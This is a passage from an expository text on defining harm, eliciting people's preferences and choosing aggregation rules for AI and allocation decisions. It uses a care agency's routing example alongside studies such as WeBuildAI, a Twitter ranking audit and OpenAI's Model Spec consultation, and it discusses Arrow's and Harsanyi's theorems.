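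Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default level, and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. The default level separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip in the United States harms the waiter, who depends on tips and almost always gets one. Where nobody expects a tip, as in some European countries, the customer only fails to benefit the waiter.

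Whether Q harms the villagers also depends on what they are entitled to expect. If they are entitled to today's service, Q does them no harm because it leaves them at that default level. If the agency's contract promises every client an improvement worth one point, Q harms them because it leaves them below the promised level, which the agency could have avoided by choosing R.

Whether a policy counts as harmful also depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the planners had never devised R, no policy on their list would have given the villagers more than Q, and Q would not count as harming them, whatever the contract promised. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver. The manufacturer says the car could only hit the fence or the vehicle ahead. The driver says it could have alerted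 him, and he would have steered clear. If he would have, his complaint is stronger, because there was an option that would have avoided his injury entirely.

Both teams also have to handle cases in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose the agency cancels a villager's visit on a day when a flood would have closed the road anyway. She would have missed the visit regardless, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the cancellation shows no harm, although the agency left her without care. Beckers and colleagues hold some facts fixed, here that the flood did not stop the visit, and then ask what the cancellation changed. Richens and colleagues trace particular causal paths, and in the standard examples they reach the same answer.

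Richens et al. and Beckers et al. disagree about a case in which a doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, as the doctor did, Richens et al.'s formula compares her action with itself and gives a harm of zero. Beckers et al. think that she clearly harmed the patient. Their definition counts this as harm if the default level is the health the patient could reasonably have expected, because he ended up below that level and would have been better off without the drug.

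Richens and colleagues partly answer this by letting the default vary with the question. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a possibly negligent decision with standard practice. The drug harmed this patient by the first comparison, but the doctor did nothing wrong by the second. Both answers seem right, and the dispute is partly about which one to call "harm".

An agency setting an objective needs to know what people will lose, whether or not its planners are at fault. If most care agencies already plan their rounds to minimise driving, P may well be standard practice, but each villager would still lose six points under it. A default level of welfare is the safer tool here, as long as the agency does not set it alone. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the level, but they see it as a strength of their definition that it lets people who disagree about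 harm see that they disagree about the default.

### Why immediate satisfaction misleads

Planners might try to avoid these difficulties by observing what people choose, or by asking how they feel straight afterwards. Social media companies rely heavily on people's behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

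Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through an online work site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets shows what the ranking adds to people's own choices about whom to follow.

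Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They reported which emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning and hostility towards the other side, and said how they now felt about both sides. The table gives the effect of the ranking in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary.

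| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that ranking by engagement increased the time people spent on the platform. A company that measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that this ranking made its users better off.

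In the audit, readers reported feeling happier with the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms want people to come back. The study covers one platform in early 2023 and records only immediate reactions, so it does not show how people felt a month later.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used the same tweets to build each person a timeline of the ones they said they valued most. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may also have shown people more of the views they already held. Only readers supplied the ratings, and even a careful measure of readers' satisfaction leaves out third parties, such as the people a hostile tweet attacks.

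Some researchers have tried to build recommendation systems on more reliable evidence than clicks. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts passive engagement only where it agrees with what users say they value. Another method models when people return to the platform, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered judgement than momentary attention does. Zhou and colleagues see the same problem in AI assistants, whose users may prefer a false but reassuring answer. They add that measures of immediate satisfaction can miss effects on what users learn and on their ability to decide for themselves.

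The care agency would have a similar problem if it asked clients to rate each visit on a tablet as the carer left. A carer who makes tea and chats may score higher than one who insists on the exercises that keep the client walking, and the harm from skipping those exercises appears only months later. Like data from the phone app, which nobody in the villages uses, the ratings would also leave out the villagers' losses under P, because a cancelled visit gets no rating.

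## Asking affected people what they want

The care agency could ask clients what they think of the policies instead of having them rate each visit. It could then learn things that no record contains, such as whether a client would give up ten minutes of each visit to keep the same carer. What the agency learns depends on how it asks, and the usual methods differ most in whether they record how strongly people feel.

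### What each kind of question records

In a *pairwise comparison*, a person sees two options and picks the better one. Most people find this easy, and RLHF usually relies on it. A single answer shows which option the person prefers, but not by how much. Ranking several options at once has the same limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often break rankings into pairs.

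Many comparisons from the same person reveal more. Researchers describe each option by its features, then look for the weights that best explain the person's choices. They often use the Bradley–Terry model:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

If a client prefers an extra morning visit to 30 more minutes of care in the afternoon, but not to 60, the model can estimate how many minutes of afternoon care the visit is worth to her, but not whether she cares about it more than her neighbour cares about his. Doubling all her weights only makes the model's predictions of her choices more certain, so large weights may mean that she cares a great deal or merely that she answers consistently.

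With ratings, people can report directly how strong their preferences are, but only on a fixed scale. Suppose each client rates the three policies from 0 to 10, giving 10 to the policy that is best for them, 0 to the worst, and the remaining one a score in proportion to their welfare.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (60 people) | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Group B (30 people) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group C (10 people) | 0 | 8.6 | 10 |
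| Average over all 100 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

A suburban resident who would lose one point of welfare under P compared with Q rates P ten points below Q. A villager who would lose six points rates P only 8.6 points below Q, because R is at the top of her scale. The ratings show how strongly each person feels about one policy relative to the others on the list, but not who has more at stake. The agency could improve them by giving everyone the same reference points, for instance by defining 0 as going without help with medicines for a week.

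People also have an incentive to exaggerate their ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive by counting only which side each person takes on each question, but that discards the information about how strongly they feel.

In a survey of principles, people say whether they agree with general rules, such as "no client should end up worse off than today". One answer can cover many cases, including policies that nobody has drawn up yet. But a client can agree with that rule and also agree that visits should go where they do the most good, without noticing that the two conflict over P. Even if she rates both as very important, the agency does not know how much of one she would give up for the other.

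In group deliberation, people discuss the choice before they answer. They can give reasons and propose options that the planners missed. A townsperson may change his mind after hearing what a lost visit means to a villager. Such an account can convey how much someone cares better than a number can, but planners can't add up a hundred such accounts. Discussion also takes time, and confident speakers can sway the result.

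### WeBuildAI and the food-rescue charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for every donation, sometimes for more than a hundred in a day, and often picked whichever was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

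For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with the charity to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each built a model of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf.

The researchers started with eight factors that people had raised in earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the race, age or sex of the people receiving the food and so biased the answers. Each participant then made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, and the researchers fitted a model to those choices. In a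 second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them later made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the first model.

Fifteen participants stayed to the end. Each compared their two models without knowing which was which, went through the cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the model trained on comparisons and five chose the one based on their written rule.

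The two methods sometimes led the same person to express different priorities. One staff member's written rule favoured recipients in poor areas, while her comparisons favoured short drives, because comparing pairs made her think about daily operations. She chose the comparison model because she found it more realistic. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers to new comparisons and the comparison model predicted 90%. An agency that selected models by predictive accuracy alone would have overruled him. He believed that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

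For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, each staff member had about 15% of the votes and each person from a recipient organisation had 3%. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring organisations, with each group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice.

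Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. The table compares the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation gets them all).

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
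| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without making drives longer. However, these results came from a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and the charity had not yet tried the algorithm in the field. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from asking people what they wanted. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, a habit any algorithm would avoid, and choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. A formula written by the staff alone would have been a better comparison, but the researchers did not test one.

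One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Travel time had less weight in many of the volunteers' models than she expected, and she wondered whether she had mainly been hearing from those who complained. Everyone said that taking part made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, but one volunteer's trust in the charity fell when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

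### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a much larger exercise, with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and twenty requests to a chatbot on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

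OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' preferences, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which it may have used along with the written rules. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

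Researchers and AI models then drafted changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views, and OpenAI decided internally which to adopt. It accepted some changes that clarified or updated the text, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. Reviewers weighed risks that the rankings could not show, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that take precedence. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

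The same participants also rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether they want the model to do something or avoid it, and the size shows how much they care. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these ratings in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. The shorter one keeps at most four criteria per request, chosen for their high average ratings and compatibility with one another.

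Shortening the list removes some people's views. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list asks the model to set out both sides and to take a clear stance. Participants rated both criteria positively on average, but the short list keeps only the first. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also checked whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the group's combined ordering of any two answers about 75% of the time, so they describe the group better than any one member.

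### Answers that change

All these methods depend on people giving much the same answers if asked again a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

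The researchers ran two studies, analysing answers from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost never changed their minds. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer around 10–18% of the time across the two studies, and 12–14% of the time on the three such pairs in the larger study. Only five of the 52 answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

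People do not seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness, since they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. They changed their answers most often when the two patients scored nearly the same under the researchers' estimates of the respondents' weights. Asking a question several times therefore gives a rough idea of how strongly someone prefers one option to the other, but not of how much the decision matters to them, because a person can waver between two considerations that both matter a great deal.

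Unstable answers are a bigger problem for a model of one person than for a vote. If each client had a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer when choosing between P and Q, the expected result would move from 60–40 to about 57–43, and P would still win. But when Boerstler and colleagues trained models on the same person's answers from different sessions, the models agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having few answers to learn from, since models of an artificial chooser whose preferences never changed agreed on only 89%.

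In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models that predicted their answers had error rates 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones, and the errors for unstable participants grew over time. Some people came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random.

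Training on everyone's latest answers would make sense if later answers were better considered, but people's choices alone don't show whether they are. Someone who uses fewer factors in the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow real changes of view and ignore noise, which requires finding out why people changed. The food charity's participants had some chance to do this for themselves. While writing a rule, one volunteer noticed having favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, and decided that size should not count.

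### People who are missing and people with nothing at stake

The people who eat the donated food took no part in WeBuildAI. Lee and colleagues explained that the charity had no contact details for them and that most knew nothing about how the food arrived. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Those staff know their clients, but they have an interest in how many donations their own organisation receives. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely and include clients in the next version. OpenAI's exercise was open only to people who could read English.

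Many studies ask people about cases that will never affect them. The kidney studies recruited members of the public through online survey companies, and no real patient's treatment depended on their answers. Having nothing to gain can make someone a fairer judge, as a person who uses no home care has no reason to favour the town over the villages. But she may not know what a missed visit is like, and she may bring prejudices that the people affected would have to live with. Das gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s. Its members relied heavily on judgements of "social worth", which favoured people with higher economic status, and an algorithm trained on their decisions would have learned to favour those people too.

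Designers can limit this by choosing what people see, as the WeBuildAI researchers did when they left out addresses. But one of the kidney studies listed each patient's past crimes and drinking, so people could take them into account. Neither choice is neutral, because hiding a fact also stops people from giving it weight for a good reason.

Another response is to collect more answers from a wider range of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The researchers also prompted a model to write candidate answers that differed from one another, because models tend to produce similar answers, and people cannot show that they disagree with a view if every answer on offer takes it. OpenAI's researchers likewise generated answers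 from several points of view.

Variety of this kind helps a general-purpose chatbot, which has users almost everywhere, but it helps less with a decision that heavily affects a few people. If a rule affects one person in 10,000, about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 people will contain nobody it affects. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the people sampled to everyone else. The care agency would still learn little about the villages from a larger sample of townspeople. It has only ten clients in the villages, so it can telephone them all, whereas a random sample of twenty clients would include two of them on average.

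## Choosing a rule to combine interests

Even if the care agency has telephoned its ten villagers, surveyed everybody else and obtained welfare numbers it trusts, it still has to combine a hundred people's gains and losses to choose one set of rounds. Aggregation rules with serious defenders lead to different policies from the same numbers.

### Adding, multiplying and looking at the worst off

The *utilitarian sum* picks the option with the greatest total welfare, which is also the one with the highest average. Here that option is P, which has 210 points, compared with 180 for Q and 115 for R.

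*Maximin* picks the option in which the worst-off person has the highest welfare. The *Nash welfare* rule picks the option with the largest product of everyone's welfare levels. Both rules depend on people's final welfare levels, so applying them requires starting levels as well as the changes. The example assumes every recipient is at level 10 today. Because a product of a hundred numbers is unwieldy, the table gives its hundredth root, which ranks the policies in the same order.

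| Policy | Level in group A (60) | Level in group B (30) | Level in group C (10) | Total gain | Lowest level | Nash welfare (hundredth root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 11 | 4 | 210 | 4 | 11.49 |
| Q | 12 | 12 | 10 | 180 | 10 | 11.78 |
| R | 11 | 11.5 | 11 | 115 | 11 | 11.15 |

Nash welfare favors Q because it multiplies people's points together, so a point matters more the less a person has. Raising someone from 4 to 5 increases the product by 25%, while raising someone from 14 to 15 increases it by only about 7%. If anyone reaches zero, the product is zero, which would happen under P if everyone started at 6.

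Maximin picks R, where the lowest level is 11. Only the level of the worst off affects the choice. If the planners could give each townsperson five more points under R without making anyone else worse off, R would rank no higher under maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by first finding the highest minimum that any option can reach, then choosing the greatest total among the options that reach it.

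Both results depend on the starting levels. If everyone starts at 17 or higher, Nash welfare picks P, because six points are then a smaller share of what a villager has. Maximin can also pick P when the majority starts out worst off. If townspeople start at 1 and everyone else at 10, the worst-off person would be a villager at 4 under P, but a townsperson at 3 under Q or 2 under R.

Das observes that researchers who design AI systems to allocate scarce resources take their measures from economics, so they mostly maximise the sum and sometimes use maximin or Nash welfare. They call the efficiency that a fairer choice gives up the *price of fairness*. Choosing Q instead of P loses 30 of 210 points (14%), and choosing R loses 95 (45%).

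Transplant programmes often put the sickest patients first, although treating healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that not giving the sickest priority would leave people feeling that society could abandon them, which harms everyone. A utilitarian could accept that reason too, since the total should include the fear felt by people other than the patients.

### One formula from the sum to maximin

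Economists often use a family of rules with one adjustable number, *a*, that sets how much priority worse-off people get:

score = sum over everyone of w^(1 − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Here w is a person's welfare level and a is zero or more. At a = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of w is used instead. When a = 0, the score ranks options by total welfare. When a = 1, it ranks them by Nash welfare, because adding the logarithms of people's levels gives the same order as multiplying the levels. As a grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, which ranks options by the worst-off person's level. The family is called *isoelastic* because a 1% rise in someone's level lowers the value of giving them another point by about a%, whatever level they started from.

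The table again assumes that everyone starts at 10.

| a | Value of a point at level 5, compared with a point at level 10 | Policy with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | P |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | P |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 2 | Q |
| 2 | 4 | Q |
| 10 | 1,024 | Q |
| 25 | about 34 million | R |

Q overtakes P when a reaches about 0.57, and R overtakes Q just below 21. To prefer R, the agency would have to value a point for someone at level 5 about two million times as highly as a point for someone at level 10, and hardly anyone believes that. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where the stakes for the worst off are much higher than in a care agency's rounds.

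### Giving losses extra weight

According to the view known as *harm-benefit asymmetry*, a harm counts for more than a benefit of equal size. The simplest way to build this into an objective is to multiply losses by a weight, k:

score = total gains − k × total losses

Compared with today's service, P brings 270 points of gains and 60 of losses, so it scores 270 − 60k. Q and R cause no losses, so they keep their scores of 180 and 115. P scores highest when k is below 1.5, and Q scores highest when k is above 1.5.

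Giving villagers extra weight had the same turning point, because they are the only people who lose under P. A weight on losses protects anyone who loses, so the planners need not decide in advance which group deserves protection. But it also protects people who benefit from an unfair arrangement. If one client has twice the help she needs and another has none, moving hours from the first to the second produces a loss that the agency would count k times. The isoelastic formula would instead favour the move, because it gives priority to people who are worse off, regardless of how they got there.

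The choice of baseline now affects the result, which it did not do with the plain sum. Measured from R, P scores 180 − 85k, Q scores 75 − 10k and R scores zero. P therefore scores highest when k is below 1.4, Q when k is between 1.4 and 7.5, and R when k is above 7.5. Measured from today's service, R would not score highest at any value of k.

Enough gains elsewhere can outweigh a loss, however large k is. At k = 3, P would beat Q again if each townsperson gained more than 5.5 points instead of 4. A planner who wants a firm limit needs a harm floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving just enough extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

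### Rules that use only rankings

An agency that distrusts its welfare numbers can ask people to rank the policies, then combine the rankings. Group A ranks them P, Q, R; group B ranks them Q, R, P; and group C ranks them R, Q, P.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here P is the Condorcet winner, because it beats both Q and R by 60 to 40. Since group A is a majority and its members agree, P would win however the other forty people ranked the options.

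The *Borda count*, which the Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm used, gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With three policies, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. P gets 120 points, all from group A, and R gets 50. Q gets 130, with 60 from group A, 60 from group B and 10 from group C. Q wins although most people prefer P, because nobody ranks Q last. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training a reward model on people's comparisons implicitly follows the Borda count, even when the model's designers meant to stay neutral.

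R affects this result even though it cannot win. Without R, P would beat Q by 60 to 40. A planner who wanted Q could therefore make Q win by adding R to the ballot.

Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the five conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
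- **Ordering:** it ranks all the options without contradiction, so that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

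When there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count violates independence, as the effect of R shows. Head-to-head voting meets every condition except ordering. If a third of voters rank three options x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

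One way out is to give up universal domain. Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if people's rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The care agency's policies fit on a line in the order P, Q, R. With an odd number of voters, the Condorcet winner is then the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Here the two people in the middle both belong to group A, so P wins.

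Arrow's theorem is therefore not a problem for this agency, but a ranking still leaves out how much the villagers stand to lose.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Arrow restricted his rules to rankings partly because he thought comparing welfare between people was meaningless. Many later economists disagreed. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around his theorem is to use richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people.

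The sum depends on these comparisons. If the agency rescales each person's welfare to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best, as in the earlier ratings from 0 to 10, P's lead over Q shrinks from 30 points out of 210 to about 1.4 out of 60.

Rescaling still compares people, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. It also makes the result depend on options that have no chance of being chosen. Suppose the planners add a fourth policy, identical to R except that it leaves each townsperson one point worse off than today. Nobody prefers it to R, but adding it lowers the bottom of the townspeople's scale. This raises their score for Q from 0.33 to 0.6, and Q now beats P by about 74.6 to 60.

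Each rule needs different information, as the table shows for the case where everyone starts at 10.

| Rule | Policy chosen | Information needed about different people's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | P | How one person's gain compares in size with another's |
| Nash welfare | Q | A meaningful zero for each person |
| Maximin | R | Who is worse off than whom |
| Borda count | Q | None |
| Head-to-head voting | P | None |

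Nash welfare does not need a common unit. Doubling every villager's number would multiply each policy's product by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But somebody still has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero, and a different zero can change which policy ranks first.

Rough comparisons are often easy, but the agency needs precise ones. If one point for a townsperson is really worth less than three-quarters of a point for anyone else, adding up the interests should lead the agency to choose Q.

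Better measurement helps only up to a point, because common methods of measuring welfare contain moral assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, discuss the *person trade-off*, which health economists use. It measures a benefit by how many people would have to receive it to matter as much as one person receiving a larger benefit. This assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it can't justify summing them to someone who rejects that assumption. The *time trade-off*, which measures how much time in one state is as good as a year in a better one, instead assumes that welfare adds up over a person's life.

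### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum from assumptions about how to judge risky choices. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present the theorem, it needs two main assumptions:

- **Expected utility:** both the individual and the moral evaluation of uncertain prospects follow the standard theory of choice under risk. The value of a gamble is then the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.
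- **Ex-ante Pareto:** if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

It follows that some weighted sum of individual utilities ranks all prospects in the order of their moral value.

An example with two clients, Ann and Bob, shows why. Suppose each might get an extra visit, and set the moral value of neither getting one at zero. In one gamble, heads gives both of them a visit and tails gives neither a visit. In another, heads gives a visit to Ann alone and tails to Bob alone. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a visit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and, by ex-ante Pareto, equally good morally. The moral value of each gamble is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so the value of visiting both must equal the value of visiting Ann alone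 plus the value of visiting Bob alone. When only Ann's outcome varies, the moral ranking has to match what is better for her, so her part of the sum is her own utility multiplied by some weight, and likewise for Bob.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on that assumption in 1955 but didn't state it explicitly until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because an ethical theory can consider imaginary cases. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the conclusion holds approximately when the other assumptions nearly hold.

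The theorem does not settle the care agency's choice, because it does not specify the weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out this gap. Any of the three policies can rank first, depending on how much weight each villager gets. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This principle makes sense only if we can compare levels of well-being between people.

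Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's "utility" measures how good gambles are for a person and need not increase in proportion to welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Adding utilities would then favour two people at level 5 over one at 10 and one at 0, though total well-being is the same in both cases. The square root corresponds to a = 0.5 in the isoelastic formula, and other finite values of a are also compatible with the theorem.

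The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. If people should maximise expected welfare when they take risks in their own lives, policies should be ranked by the sum of welfare. If people should be cautious on their own behalf, the ranking should favour the worse off to a matching degree. Within the isoelastic family, the choice between P and Q depends on one gamble. Suppose a person at level 10 could swap it for an even chance of level 5 or some higher level. If a higher level of 17 or less is enough to justify the swap, P is the better policy. If it would take clearly more than 17, Q is better. This question may be no easier to answer than the choice between P and Q, but people can think about it in terms of their own lives.

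Both of Harsanyi's main assumptions have critics. In the gamble where heads helps Ann and tails helps Bob, one of them is certain to miss out, while in the other gamble they always end up equal. Someone who cares about equality can prefer the second gamble even though each person's prospects are the same in both, and so reject ex-ante Pareto for uncertain choices. The economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility to moral evaluation. If the agency has one spare visit and two equally needy clients, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the visit to Ann. On Harsanyi's assumptions, the coin toss is no better, because its value is the average of two equally good outcomes.

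Harsanyi's result also requires people to agree about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel would be good. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) examines an AI system that serves two principals. If they hold the same beliefs, the system should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities; otherwise it could do better for one without doing worse for the other. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the system has observed. Two partners in a care agency who disagreed about whether a new route would save time might both accept shifting weights, since each expects to be proved right.

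Researchers in AI alignment have often used Harsanyi's theorem to justify building a system around a weighted sum, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do in their framework. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, however, that even people who accept the sum as an ideal may often do better in practice with another rule. The care agency has a reason to agree if it doubts its welfare numbers, since the sum depends on their accuracy.

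### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made a more basic objection to the sum. A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist for the sake of comfort later, because she will have both the pain and the comfort. He argued that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. Under P, the villagers lose six points and other people gain four, so the villagers get nothing in return, however large the total is.

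Utilitarians can reply that Harsanyi never treats society as a person. His ex-ante Pareto principle, which he called the "individualism postulate", makes the moral ranking depend only on what is good for each individual. The rule of summing utilities then follows from combining individual evaluations consistently.

That answers the objection that utilitarians invent a super-person who enjoys the total, but it does not explain why a villager should accept the result. Ex-ante Pareto covers only prospects that are good for everyone. P is bad for the villagers, so nobody can appeal to their agreement.

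Harsanyi's *impartial observer* comes closer to an explanation. The observer must choose a policy knowing that she has an equal chance of becoming any of the hundred recipients. Under P, she has a 60% chance of gaining four points, a 30% chance of gaining one and a 10% chance of losing six, for an average gain of 2.1. Her average gain under Q is 1.8. If she maximises expected welfare, she chooses P, and she has taken the villagers' position seriously because she might have ended up in it. But a critic can reply that the observer's gamble cannot justify the actual villagers' loss, because they never had a 60% chance of living in town.

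Utilitarians also suspect that the objection confuses welfare with the things that produce it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post about a proposal to have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew and understood more. It argues that our intuitions about how to share out good things are unreliable guides to sharing out utility. Most people would give a spare hour of care to someone who has none rather than to someone who has ten. Maximising total welfare already favours the person with none, because the hour helps that person more, so adding a preference for equality would count the same consideration twice.

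This is a good reply to anyone who objects to P because villagers would lose *hours*, but it does not work against someone who accepts the welfare numbers and still thinks ten people should not each lose six points so that sixty can each gain four. To reject that view, a utilitarian has to defend the assumptions behind the sum, including the claim that people should maximise expected welfare in their own lives.

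### When people misreport what they want

Every result so far depends on people answering honestly. If all sixty townspeople falsely rank Q last, below R, then under the Borda count Q drops from 130 points to 70 and R rises from 50 to 110. P stays at 120 and wins, so each townsperson gains four points instead of two. Eleven false rankings would be enough for P to win, because they would lower Q to 119.

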